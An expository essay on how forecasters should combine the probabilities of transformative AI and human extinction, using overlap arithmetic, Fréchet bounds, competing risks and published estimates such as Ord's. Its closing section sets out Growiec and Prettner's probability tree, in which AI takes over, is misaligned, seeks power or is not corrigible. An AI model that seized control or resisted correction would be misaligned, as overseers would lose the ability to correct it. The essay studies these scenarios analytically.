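A forecaster could assume that extinction occurs only in futures with transformative AI, rather than only in futures without it. The chance of at least one outcome would then equal the chance of transformative AI.

This is often a reasonable way to think about AI takeover. In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the first step toward catastrophe is that people can build AI that has advanced abilities, can plan, and understands strategy. AI that could take over the world would usually count as transformative under a capability test. But the model covers only catastrophes caused by misaligned AI, and humanity could die out in other ways.

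Growiec and Prettner report that, as of March 2026, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with about 3 percentage points due to AI. In their account of Ord's estimate, about 10 of 16.7 percentage points come from transformative AI. In both estimates, about two-fifths of the risk comes from other causes.

The share of extinction risk outside T should be less than two-fifths, because some of the non-AI causes could lead to extinction after transformative AI arrives. Suppose T has a 60% chance under a capability test, all 3 percentage points of AI risk in the Metaculus estimate fall inside T, and the other 2 points are spread evenly over futures with and without transformative AI. Then 4.2 points of the risk are inside T and 0.8 points are outside. Adding the probabilities of T and X would overstate the combined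 probability by 4.2 points, whereas using T alone would understate it by 0.8. With these numbers, assuming that all extinction risk falls inside T is wrong, but much more accurate than assuming that T and X are mutually exclusive.

Defining transformative AI by economic growth could reverse the result. If AI always caused extinction before growth rose, the 3 points of AI risk would fall outside T. Using T alone would then miss almost 4 points, while adding the two probabilities would overcount by only about 1. A forecaster therefore needs to know which test of transformative AI the forecast used before choosing between the two shortcuts.

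### When a forecaster may treat the outcomes as exclusive

A forecaster can make two outcomes mutually exclusive by wording them that way. "Transformative AI arrives by 2100 and people are alive at the end of that year" and "humans are extinct by the end of 2100" cannot both be true, so their probabilities can be added. But the forecaster then has to estimate the first outcome as worded, because a published probability of transformative AI will usually be too high for it. The forecaster cannot assume that outcomes from separate forecasts of transformative AI and extinction are exclusive if neither question rules out the other outcome.

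## How much the overlap changes the combined probability

If transformative AI and extinction can both happen, adding P(T) and P(X) overstates the chance of at least one. The excess is exactly the overlap, as the four cells of the table show. Let a be the probability of "both", b of "transformative AI with survival", c of "extinction without transformative AI" and d of "neither". Then:

- P(T) = a + b
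- P(X) = a + c
- P(T or X) = a + b + c

The sum of P(T) and P(X) is 2a + b + c, which counts a twice, because "both" lies in the row for T and also in the column for X. Subtracting it once gives the addition formula:

P(T or X) = P(T) + P(X) − P(T and X)

By the multiplication rule, the overlap is P(T) × P(X | T), so the formula can also take this form:

P(T or X) = P(T) + P(X) − P(T) × P(X | T)

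It holds whether or not T and X are independent, and whatever causes the extinction. A forecaster can also start from P(T) and add only the probability of X without T, which is c. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) use both methods in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* to test whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent.

Using P(T) alone leaves out c. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns against a similar omission, because leaving out existential risk that arises without a civilization-scale catastrophe means assuming that its probability is zero.

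### A forecast of 60% and 15%

The forecaster from the opening example gives T a 60% chance and X a 15% chance. The table shows the combined probability under four assumptions about the overlap.

| Assumption | Both | At least one | Neither | P(X given T) | P(X given no T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T and X are mutually exclusive | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 37.5% |
| T and X are independent | 9% | 66% | 34% | 15% | 15% |
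| 12 of the 15 points of extinction risk fall inside T | 12% | 63% | 37% | 20% | 7.5% |
| All extinction risk falls inside T | 15% | 60% | 40% | 25% | 0% |

If 12 of the 15 points fall inside T, adding the two probabilities counts those 12 points twice and puts the chance of "neither" at 25% instead of 37%. A government that used this sum to plan its pension system would put the chance of a fairly ordinary century at one in four, when its estimates imply more than one in three.

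A forecaster can use the last two columns to choose between the rows. This forecaster would have to believe that humanity has a 37.5% chance of dying out without transformative AI in order to hold that T and X are exclusive. That is far above Ord's estimate of one in 30 for engineered pathogens, and natural causes add almost nothing. A 37.5% chance could be plausible only if the definition of T left out most of the AI systems capable of killing everyone.

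Treating the two events as independent assumes that the arrival of transformative AI makes no difference to the chance of extinction. Someone who thinks transformative AI makes extinction more likely should expect an overlap of more than 9 points, and so a combined probability between 60% and 66%. Someone who thinks it makes extinction less likely, perhaps because it would help to stop pandemics, should put the combined probability between 66% and 75%.

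### The smallest and largest possible overlap

A forecaster who has no idea how T and X affect each other can still put limits on the overlap:

max(0, P(T) + P(X) − 1) ≤ P(T and X) ≤ min(P(T), P(X))

The upper limit holds because the chance of both outcomes cannot exceed the chance of either one. The lower limit comes from the addition formula. The chance of at least one outcome cannot exceed 100%, so if P(T) and P(X) add up to more than 100%, the overlap must be at least as large as the excess.

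These are the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. Paleka and colleagues include them among their tests, along with the matching limits for the combined probability:

max(P(T), P(X)) ≤ P(T or X) ≤ min(1, P(T) + P(X))

If the two probabilities are 60% and 15%, the overlap can be anywhere from 0 to 15 points, so the combined probability can be anywhere from 60% to 75%. It is 75% only if the two events are mutually exclusive, which is possible with these numbers but is the most extreme case.

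Suppose another forecaster gives T a 90% chance and X a 25% chance. These add up to 115%, so the overlap must be at least 15 points, and it can be as high as 25. These bounds follow from the two numbers alone, without any theory of how AI might cause extinction.

An overlap of only 15 points would still be strange to believe, because it implies that humanity dies out in every future without transformative AI. Those futures have a total probability of 10%, and extinction would take up all of it, leaving 75% for transformative AI with survival and nothing for "neither". If the forecaster instead gave humanity a 10% chance of extinction if transformative AI does not arrive, extinction without transformative AI would account for only 1 point. The overlap would then be 24 points and the combined probability 91%.

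### Why rescaling to 100% does not repair the sum

Dividing both probabilities by 1.15 reduces their total from 115% to 100%, with about 78% for T and 22% for X. This still leaves the overlap at zero, and it makes "neither" impossible. It also lowers the chance of transformative AI by 12 points, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI. If the forecaster had given X a 50% chance, rescaling would have cut T to 64%. Fear of a pandemic would then make transformative AI look less likely, even if the forecaster expected the pandemic to come long after it.

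The same rule would change the forecast of 60% and 15% to 80% and 20%, because 60% and 15% add up to less than 100%. Few people would make that change, since they can see that the remaining 25% might be the probability of neither outcome.

Rescaling is appropriate for a partition, a set of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, as Pettigrew (2017) explains in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*. In his example, an expert gives a 50% chance that the next flu pandemic will come in 2019 and a 10% chance that it won't. These should add up to 100% but come to only 60%. Multiplying both by the same factor gives 83% and 17%, while adding the same amount to both gives 70% and 30%. Pettigrew shows that each correction makes the smallest possible change to the expert's numbers, but under a different measure of distance. So even where a correction is appropriate, we still have to choose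 which one to use.

Exactly one of four outcomes must occur: both T and X, only T, only X, or neither. The probabilities of these four cells must therefore add up to 100%, so if a forecaster guesses them separately and they add up to 110%, rescaling them is reasonable. The overall probabilities of T and X don't have to add up to 100%, because both can happen and so can neither.

Imagining bets on the two outcomes makes the error clearer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who thinks the Democrats and the Republicans each have a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. An opponent could sell this forecaster a bet on each party for 60 cents that pays $1 if that party wins. The opponent would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, because only one party can win. The forecaster therefore has to change the probabilities.

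At 90% and 25%, the opponent would collect $1.15 for bets on T and X but would have to pay $2 if both happened. There is no guaranteed profit, so the forecaster can keep both probabilities and should give up the assumption of exclusivity. (Nobody could collect on a bet about human extinction, of course, but the test only concerns whether the numbers fit together.)

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) explains the theorem behind this test. A set of probabilities is coherent if it fits some possible assignment of probabilities to every outcome. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set is coherent exactly when no combination of bets guarantees a profit against it. To apply the theorem, the paper divides the possibilities into "atoms", the finest outcomes that the events can distinguish. For T and X, the atoms are the four cells.

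### How exclusivity distorts the risk of extinction

If transformative AI and extinction are mutually exclusive, P(X | T) is zero and the probability of extinction from all causes, P(X), can't be higher than 1 − P(T). A forecaster who puts P(T) at 60% can then put P(X) no higher than 40%. The limit falls to 10% when P(T) is 90%, and to 1% when P(T) is 99%.

To see how P(X) ought to respond, it helps to split it between futures with and without transformative AI:

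P(X) = P(T) × P(X | T) + P(no T) × P(X | no T)

The overlap affects whether news about AI makes extinction look more or less likely. Suppose that after a year of rapid progress in AI, the forecaster raises T from 60% to 90% and leaves the two conditional probabilities of extinction unchanged. If 12 of the 15 points fell inside T, those probabilities were 20% with transformative AI and 7.5% without it, so P(X) rises from 15% to 18.75%. Under exclusivity, they were zero and 37.5%, so P(X) falls to 3.75%.

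Transformative AI could lower P(X) if it prevented more extinctions than it caused. But a forecaster should reach that conclusion by weighing AI's dangers against the protection it might offer, and assuming exclusivity fixes the conclusion before the forecaster considers any evidence. In practice, the conditional probabilities might also change, since AI that arrives sooner leaves less time to make it safe.

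### Averaging several views

The arithmetic gets harder when a forecaster combines several people's views or is undecided between two. Suppose two views deserve equal weight. On one view, transformative AI is very likely and fairly dangerous, and on the other it is less likely and less dangerous.

| | P(T) | P(X given T) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely and dangerous | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Less likely and less dangerous | 30% | 10% | 3% |
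| Average | 60% | 20% | 15% |

The average overlap is 15%. If the forecaster averages the first two columns and then multiplies, they get 60% × 20%, or 12%, which is a fifth too low.

The 20% is wrong because the arrival of transformative AI would be evidence for the view on which it was likely. The "likely and dangerous" view contributes 45 of the 60 percentage points in the average probability of transformative AI. Given transformative AI, that view therefore deserves three-quarters of the weight, and the chance of extinction is 25%. Multiplying 60% by 25% gives the correct 15%. Pettigrew notes that this problem is general. If the weights stay the same, averaging people's probabilities and then conditioning on evidence usually gives a different answer from conditioning first and then averaging.

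Multiplying the averages can also overstate the combined probability. If the person who thought transformative AI very likely gave only a 10% chance of extinction from it, and the person who thought it less likely gave 30%, each would have an overlap of 9%, but multiplying the averages would still give 12%.

Averaging can hide an overlap that one person's probabilities require. Suppose that each person in the table thinks T and X are independent, so their overall probabilities of extinction are 30% and 10%. For the person who gives T a 90% chance, the two probabilities add up to 120%, so T and X must overlap by at least 20 points. The averages are 60% for T and 20% for X, which add up to only 80%. A reader who saw only the averages could assume the outcomes are exclusive and report a combined probability of 80%, when the true average is 65%. Assuming independence would also give too high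 a figure, 68%, because averaging does not always preserve the independence that both people assumed. Pettigrew lists this failure among the standard objections to averaging.

One remedy is to average the four cells and then add up whichever cells are needed. Pettigrew shows that, for simple weighted averages, this always gives the same result as averaging each probability directly. Several people's values of P(T), P(X) or the overlap can therefore be averaged directly, as long as the weights stay the same. Averaging conditional probabilities and then multiplying them can give a different result.

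The cells can also reveal beliefs that a forecaster's separate probabilities for T and X do not show. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes a man who asks two professors whether former US president Richard Nixon lived in New Jersey or California. They give him probabilities for four possibilities, which combine each state with Nixon being or not being an extraterrestrial. A professor who gave a high probability to the extraterrestrial cells would lose all credibility, but nobody would notice from the totals for New Jersey and California alone. Similarly, two forecasters could both give 60% for T and 15% for X while one believed that transformative AI guarantees survival and the other thought it the main threat to humanity. A survey that publishes only the average or median answer to each question hides such differences.

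### Filling in the four cells

A forecaster can avoid most of these errors by estimating three probabilities and working out the rest:

1. Choose one horizon, and write down what counts as T and as X.
2. Estimate P(T), the chance that transformative AI arrives by the horizon.
3. Estimate P(X | T), the chance that humans are extinct by the horizon if transformative AI arrives. This should include every cause of extinction, even those unrelated to AI.
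4. Estimate P(X | no T), the chance that humans are extinct by the horizon if transformative AI does not arrive by then.
5. Multiply to fill in the four cells.
6. Add up the cells that answer the question.

For the fifth step, the table gives each cell's formula, with P(T) at 60%, P(X | T) at 20% and P(X | no T) at 7.5%.

| Cell | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both | P(T) × P(X given T) | 12% |
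| Transformative AI with survival | P(T) × (1 − P(X given T)) | 48% |
| Extinction without transformative AI | (1 − P(T)) × P(X given no T) | 3% |
| Neither | (1 − P(T)) × (1 − P(X given no T)) | 37% |

The chance of at least one outcome is 12 + 48 + 3, or 63%. The chance of extinction is 12 + 3, or 15%. The cells add up to 100%, and the overlap stays within the Fréchet bounds, for any three probabilities the forecaster starts with.

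The combined probability does not depend on P(X | T). If the forecaster raised the chance that transformative AI leads to extinction from 20% to 80%, the overlap would rise to 48% and the chance of extinction to 51%. The chance of at least one outcome would still be 63%, because the extra extinctions would all occur in futures with transformative AI, which were already counted.

People who guess the probability of "both" directly often contradict their own estimates for the separate events. In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) analyzed an experiment in which 83 people estimated how often types of weather occur in Ireland, alone and in pairs such as "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold". In 49% of cases, people rated the "and" combination as more likely than one of its parts, which breaks the upper Fréchet bound. In 51% of cases, they rated the "or" combination as less likely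 than one of its parts.

On average, though, the answers fitted the addition formula to within one point on a scale of 100. Costello and Watts explain this by supposing that people estimate probabilities by recalling past cases and misremember some of them at random. Such errors tend to raise the estimates of rare events, because in most past cases the event didn't happen, and misremembering those cases adds to the count. If people misremember 5% of cases, an event with a true probability of 1% gets an average estimate of 5.9%. These errors cancel out in the addition formula. People have no past extinctions of their own species to recall, so the model may not apply to X. But if individuals make such basic errors about the weather, there is little reason to trust a direct guess at the overlap between T and X.

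At the fourth step, a forecaster may mistakenly enter the overall chance of extinction for P(X | no T). *Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions* (2009) reports a similar mistake. Experts can usually give the chance of throat cancer for a smoker, but when asked about a non-smoker, most tend to give the chance for people in general. A forecaster who did the same would enter 15% instead of 7.5%. The four cells would still add up to 100%, but the chance of extinction would come to 18%. Comparing that with the forecaster's separate estimate of 15% would reveal the error.

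Transformative AI might fail to arrive because people had already died out, so P(X | no T) can be higher than a forecaster would estimate by imagining a century in which AI develops slowly.

People who ask a language model for these probabilities should check the answers in the same way. Andrews and Sarkar asked an open-weight OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, about the next day's returns on pairs of stocks. When they added questions about joint outcomes to those about each stock, the profit an opponent could guarantee rose by about a quarter of a cent per dollar staked. This rise is small, and part of it could come simply from asking more questions. But in a separate comparison with the number of questions held fixed, the model was again less coherent when the events had more complex logical connections.

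Passing these checks does not make a forecast accurate. Someone who was certain that transformative AI would arrive and that humanity would survive could fill in the cells without contradiction and still be badly wrong. Among the language models that Paleka and colleagues tested in 2024, consistency on conditional probabilities correlated strongly with accuracy, at above 0.9 on some checks. However, adjusting a model's answers to make them more consistent did not make its forecasts more accurate.

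## Why it matters which event comes first

If humans die out first, they can never build transformative AI. If transformative AI comes first, humans can still die out, whether the next day or centuries later. (AI systems that outlived people might become transformative on their own, but leaving that possibility aside keeps the arithmetic simple.)

Much of the intuition that T and X exclude each other may come from this asymmetry. Either T comes first, X comes first, or neither happens by 2100, and these outcomes are mutually exclusive. But T and X could both happen by 2100, since transformative AI could arrive in 2050 and humans could die out in 2080. People go wrong when they think about which event comes first but add the probabilities that each happens by 2100.

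T can only happen while humans are still around, so if it happens, it comes first. The probability of T is therefore the probability that T comes first. X can come first or second, and only the probability that it comes first is added to P(T) to get the combined probability.

### Competing risks

Medical statisticians often deal with this problem, because a patient can die before developing the condition being studied. Kim (2024), in *Competing risks data in clinical oncology*, distinguishes two versions. In classic competing risks, each event rules out the other. In semi-competing risks, only one event rules out the other, so the same person can experience both, as *A New Parametric Accelerated Failure Time Model for Semi‐Competing Risks Data* points out. For example, a patient who dies can't get an infection afterwards, but a patient with an infection can still die. T and X are semi-competing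 because T can't happen after X, but X can happen after T.

Statisticians also distinguish the net probability of an event, which is its chance of happening if nothing else could intervene, from the crude probability, which is its chance when another event may come first. *Are competing risks models appropriate to describe implant failure?* illustrates the difference with 1,000 simulated patients. Each patient's implant would fail at a random time within ten years, and each patient dies at a random time within the same ten years. If no patient died, every implant would fail by year ten, so the net probability of failure is 100%. But death is as likely as failure to come first, so the crude probability is 50%.

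Someone comparing two brands of implant may want the net probability, while a patient deciding whether to have the operation may care more about the crude one. Similarly, a net forecast of T describes how fast people could develop the technology, and a crude forecast gives the chance that they will.

Many AI timelines are net forecasts, meaning they assume that human extinction doesn't happen first. Forecasters who extrapolate trends in computing power usually leave out that risk, and some surveys tell experts to assume that science continues without major disruption. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* describes such estimates as applying to "an ideal world where the other types of events do not exist".

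Adding net probabilities can give a total above 100%. Kim's example is a group of 81 older patients who had a transplant of blood-forming cells after intensive preparatory treatment. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard way to estimate survival, counts patients who die from the treatment as if they had left the study and could still relapse. It gave a 58% chance of death from treatment within three years and a 50% chance of relapse. These add up to 108%, although some patients were alive and free of disease. When Kim allowed for the competition between the two events, the figures fell to 50% and 30%.

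The corrected figures can be added because Kim counts only whichever event comes first. A forecast of T corrected in the same way still could not safely be added to P(X), because P(X) includes extinctions that follow transformative AI. A forecaster who starts with a net timeline therefore needs to reduce P(T) to allow for extinction coming first and exclude from P(X) any extinction that follows transformative AI.

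The first correction usually assumes that the two events are independent. Kim calls this assumption untestable, because nobody can observe when a patient who died from treatment would have relapsed. Similarly, if people died out in 2040, nobody could find out when transformative AI would otherwise have arrived. An arms race might bring both dates forward, which would make the assumption wrong.

### An example with constant hazards

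Suppose the hazard is 4% a year for transformative AI and 0.1% a year for extinction from other causes. If both hazards are constant and independent, the chance that neither event has happened after t years is exp(−0.041t). After 20 years this is 44.0%, so the chance that at least one has happened is 56.0%.

Each event's share of that 56.0% matches its share of the total hazard:

- Transformative AI comes first: (4 / 4.1) × 56.0% = 54.6%
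- Other extinction comes first: (0.1 / 4.1) × 56.0% = 1.4%

Now suppose transformative AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone as soon as it arrives. That adds an AI-caused extinction risk of 5.5%, a tenth of 54.6%.

| Outcome within 20 years | Probability |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI, then immediate extinction | 5.5% |
| Transformative AI with survival | 49.1% |
| Extinction before transformative AI | 1.4% |
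| Neither | 44.0% |

P(T) is 54.6% and P(X) is 6.8%. Adding them gives 61.4%, but the combined probability is 56.0%, because the sum counts the 5.5% probability of AI-caused extinction twice. The remaining 0.1-point difference is due to rounding.

Confusing net and crude probabilities matters much less here. If extinction could not happen first, the chance of transformative AI within 20 years (the net probability) would be 55.1%, only half a percentage point higher than the crude probability. If the hazard of extinction from causes other than AI were 2% a year, the crude probability would fall to 46.6%, while the net probability would stay at 55.1%. Only people who are very worried about dangers other than AI need to adjust their timelines much.

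The 45.4% chance that transformative AI does not arrive includes 1.4 percentage points in which humans go extinct first, so it is not the chance that life goes on as before. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* warns against this kind of misreading, since the people who avoid one event include those who experienced a competing event first.

The example assumes that other causes of extinction disappear once transformative AI arrives. If their hazard stayed at 0.1% a year, they would add about 0.6 percentage points to both P(X) and the overlap. Adding P(T) and P(X) would then give 62.0%, while the combined probability would still be 56.0%.

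### When extinction takes time

AI-caused extinction may come long after transformative AI, as in the scenarios where the side effects of growth build up. The overlap then depends on how much time remains before the horizon. Let f(s) be the probability density of transformative AI arriving s years from now, with humans still alive, and let D(u) be the chance that extinction follows within u years of its arrival. For a horizon t years away:

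P(T and X) = ∫₀ᵗ f(s) × D(t − s) ds

If transformative AI arrives in year s, t − s years remain in which extinction could follow, and the integral adds up the results for every possible year of arrival. Statisticians use a similar structure, the illness–death model, in which people can go from healthy to ill, healthy to dead, or ill to dead, with a separate hazard for each step.

The table uses the same hazards of 4% and 0.1%. Transformative AI still leads to extinction in 10% of cases, but the table varies the delay before extinction, which is zero, exactly 10 years or exactly 30 years.

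| Horizon | T | At least one | Both, no delay | Both, 10-year delay | Both, 30-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 32.8% | 33.6% | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 years | 54.6% | 56.0% | 5.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| 50 years | 85.0% | 87.1% | 8.5% | 7.9% | 5.5% |
| 100 years | 95.9% | 98.3% | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.2% |

The delay changes only the overlap, and so the size of the error from adding.

With a 30-year delay and a 20-year horizon, that error is zero because no AI-caused extinction can happen in time. P(X) is just the 1.4% from other causes, which can be added directly to 54.6%. A forecaster who expects only slow catastrophes can therefore treat T and X as almost mutually exclusive over a short horizon. Over 50 years, adding the probabilities would give a result 5.5 percentage points too high. Over a century, the delay hardly matters because transformative AI usually arrives early enough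 for even a slow extinction to happen within that period.

### A forecast in which wars and pandemics derail AI

Extinction is the most extreme way AI development could stop, but a lesser disaster could delay it past the horizon. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) included such disasters in their forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which they entered in a contest run by Open Philanthropy. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less and is already in use on a large scale. This definition is stricter than most tests of T. Their forecast multiplies ten probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it.

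| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | Not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots are in mass production | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by AI's own advice or actions | 90% | 95% |
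| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by economic depression | 95% | 98% |
| All steps | 0.4% | 41% |

The arithmetic is right. For 2043, the first five steps, on technology and cost, multiply to 1.1%, and the last five, on derailments, multiply to 38%. The low forecast therefore comes mostly from technology and cost.

The derailment figures are rough judgments. For war, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders relied on forecasts of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and of a wider conflict. They estimated a 40% chance of severe war and a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline, for a 30% chance of derailment. For pandemics, they allowed 5% for natural outbreaks and 5% for engineered ones. They gave depressions a 10% chance over 20 years and assumed that half would cause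 enough delay to miss the deadline.

Nearly all of these derailments would leave billions of people alive. If one delayed transformative AGI past 2043, the outcome would usually count as "neither" in a forecast for 2043. It might still count as T in a forecast for 2100, since people would have had decades to recover. That is why Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise their probability of avoiding derailment by war to 90% for 2100.

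Even in this model, a severe war and transformative AGI can both happen. Of the 40% of futures with a severe war, a quarter don't have a long enough delay, which is 10% of all futures. Adding the 60% with no severe war gives the 70% in the table, so about one in seven of the futures that pass this step include a severe war.

The order of events also determines which disasters count as derailments. If transformative AGI released a pandemic, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would not count it, because it would come too late to delay AGI. Their figures therefore don't measure how dangerous the technology would be after it arrived.

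In the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one commenter argued that the model conflates chronological order with logical order. If the first five steps have only a 1% chance of happening by 2043, they will probably happen just before the deadline in the rare futures where they do. That would leave little time for a derailment afterwards, so a 62% chance of derailment looks far too high.

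Sanders replied that the derailments come before transformative AGI. He restated the first part of the model as the chance of developing it "assuming no derailments", and the second as the chance of being derailed when the world is otherwise on track. In competing-risks terms, the first part is a net probability and the second converts it to a crude one. This answers the objection about timing, but Sanders accepted a related criticism. If the world were on track to expand chip production massively, much less of that production might depend on Taiwan, so the model's estimate of the risk of derailment by war may be too high.

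The same commenter pointed out that the model has no shocks that speed AI up. A boom could bring in investment, just as a depression could drive it away. If three such shocks each had a 5% chance of putting the world on track, the forecast would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. With a 1% chance each, it would rise to about 3%. The commenter chose these numbers for illustration, but they show how much the result depends on assuming that major upheavals only cause delay.

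The forecast is now mainly of historical interest. In late 2022, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected probabilities of up to 17% for imminent nuclear war or nuclear weapon use. Neither happened, though events with such low probabilities usually don't. Expectations about AI have changed far more. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many experts began predicting in early 2026 that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development, was imminent. The 60% and 40% probabilities for software now look much too low, though the test also requires cheap robots and low running costs.

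Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves advised readers who expected transformative AGI within five or ten years to lower the estimates of derailment risk substantially. They put the combined chance that war, pandemics or depressions would derail it at 40% over about 20 years. If the yearly risks stayed the same and the technology were only five years away, the chance would fall to about 12%, and many of the delayed projects could still finish before 2043.

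### Several causes of extinction

Humanity can only die out once, so the different causes of extinction are classic competing risks. If each probability is the chance that a particular cause will be the one that kills everyone, they can be added. If each is a net probability, meaning the chance that a cause would kill everyone if nothing else did so first, the total for independent risks r₁ to rₙ is:

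1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

Ord's estimates show how much the choice matters. In Aird's (2020) database, Ord gives a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 50 from a group of other human-made dangers, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* also lists 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 1,000 from other environmental damage. Natural risks add only about 0.02 percentage points.

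These estimates add up to 19.0%, or 17.8% if they are combined as independent net risks. Ord's own total is 1 in 6, or 16.7%. All three figures are compatible with his rounding, since he says each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Other disagreements are much larger. James Fodor argues in *Critical review of The Precipice* that Ord's estimates are too high. He puts the existential risk from unaligned AI at 0.05%, 200 times lower than Ord's figure.

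The risks may not be independent, either. *Compound existential risk* gives the example of climate change, which might be a small danger in itself but could raise international tensions and trigger an AI race. If several dangers tend to be high in the same futures, their combined probability is lower than if they were independent, because more of the catastrophes overlap. In the extreme case where the smaller catastrophes happened only in futures that also had an AI catastrophe, Ord's total would be 10%.

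Even a precise total would not give P(X), because Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe, and people who survived one could still go extinct later.

### How the value of reducing one risk depends on the others

When several dangers could each end humanity, preventing one is worth less if another is likely to kill everyone anyway. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, work out what this means for someone with a fixed budget. If the risks are independent and sᵢ is the chance of surviving risk i, the chance of surviving all of them is:

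S = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

If each dollar spent on risk i raises sᵢ by aᵢ, it raises S by S × aᵢ / sᵢ. The next dollar should therefore go to the risk with the highest aᵢ / sᵢ. A risk should get more money if it is cheaper to reduce or if people are less likely to survive it.

In Elga and colleagues' example, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% brings the overall chance of survival to 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% brings it to only 3.2%, even though that is an increase of 40 percentage points rather than 5.

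Elga and colleagues tested whether people follow this logic. In the first experiment, 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent risks in each of six tasks. They correctly gave more to risks that were cheaper to reduce, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. The same pattern appeared when the researchers reworded the tasks to emphasize the chances of survival.

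For small risks the effect is modest, as Ord notes in an appendix to *The Precipice*. On his estimates, people have a 90% chance of surviving unaligned AI and a 96.7% chance of surviving engineered pandemics, so cutting the AI risk by one point is worth only about 7% more than cutting the pandemic risk by one point. But if AI has a 95% chance of causing extinction, eliminating the pandemic risk would raise the chance of survival only from 4.8% to 5.0%.

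*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* shows that the top-ranked risk is often ranked first partly because someone overestimated its probability. In its example, a threat with a true probability of 0.25% gets an estimate of 2% and so outranks a threat that is really four times as likely. Elga and colleagues' rule favors risks that look hard to survive, so it can direct extra money toward risks that have been overestimated in this way.

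The rule also ignores the order of events. In the 20-year hazard example, eliminating every cause of extinction except AI would prevent the 1.36% chance that humans die out before transformative AI arrives. But total extinction risk would fall by only 1.32 percentage points, because transformative AI would still arrive within the 20 years in about a third of the cases where extinction was prevented, and a tenth of those would end in extinction anyway. If transformative AI had a 50% chance of killing everyone, the reduction would be 1.13 points.

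## A probability tree that places AI-caused extinction inside transformative AI

Growiec and Prettner arrange their scenarios as a decision tree in which AI doom can occur only after transformative AI (T) arrives. The tree's probability of doom therefore equals the probability that both T and doom occur.

### The four forks

The tree has four forks. Each probability after the first is conditional on the path that leads to it.

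- p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period.
- p₂ is the chance that AI then takes over, meaning that it makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere.
- p₃ is the chance that AI which takes over is misaligned from the start.
- p₄ is the chance that AI which starts out aligned is not corrigible, meaning that it will not correct its goals when conditions change or a mistake in them comes to light.

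Growiec and Prettner expect competition to push companies into handing decisions to AI. They also expect AI to seek power, since power helps with almost any goal. Either way, they think a takeover would be irreversible, so people would have to get the AI's goals right beforehand.

There are two routes to doom. In one, transformative AI arrives, takes over and is misaligned, which has probability p₁p₂p₃. In the other, the AI is aligned when it takes over but fails to correct itself later, which has probability p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. No future can follow both routes, so their probabilities add:

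p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The formula can also take this form:

p(doom) = p₁p₂ × [1 − (1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]

The part in square brackets is the chance that an AI in control fails at least one of the two tests, alignment and corrigibility. The formula multiplies this chance by p₁, so doom can never be more probable than the arrival of transformative AI.

### Adding arrival and doom

In the row that Growiec and Prettner label "Radically Agnostic", all four probabilities are 0.5.

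| Outcome | Formula | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 1 − p₁ | 50% |
| Transformative AI without takeover | p₁(1 − p₂) | 25% |
| Doom from AI misaligned at takeover | p₁p₂p₃ | 12.5% |
| Doom from AI that is aligned but not corrigible | p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄ | 6.25% |
| Takeover by aligned, corrigible AI ("cornucopia") | p₁p₂(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄) | 6.25% |

Doom has a probability of 18.75% and transformative AI without doom has a probability of 31.25%, which together make up the 50% chance that transformative AI arrives. Because that 50% already includes doom, the chance that arrival, doom or both happen is 50%, and the chance that neither happens is also 50%. Adding 18.75% to the 50% would count doom twice, giving 68.75% for at least one and less than a third for neither.

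The tree also shows why the probabilities of arrival and doom add up to 190% in Eliezer Yudkowsky's row. In that row, takeover and misalignment are both certain once transformative AI arrives, so doom is as likely as arrival, and the chance of at least one of the two is 95%. The row has no value for p₄ because no aligned AI reaches the last fork.

The branch values are illustrations, not the named people's views. Each person's public estimate is a single p(doom), which can't determine four unknowns, so many other sets of values would fit it equally well.

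### Similar risks, different futures

Three of the rows have a p(doom) between 15% and 20%. Growiec and Prettner matched them to public estimates by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (20%), Dario Amodei (10–25%) and Elon Musk (10–20%).

| | Radically Agnostic (Bengio) | Machines of Loving Grace (Amodei) | Grok Will Know Better (Musk) |
|---|---|---|---|
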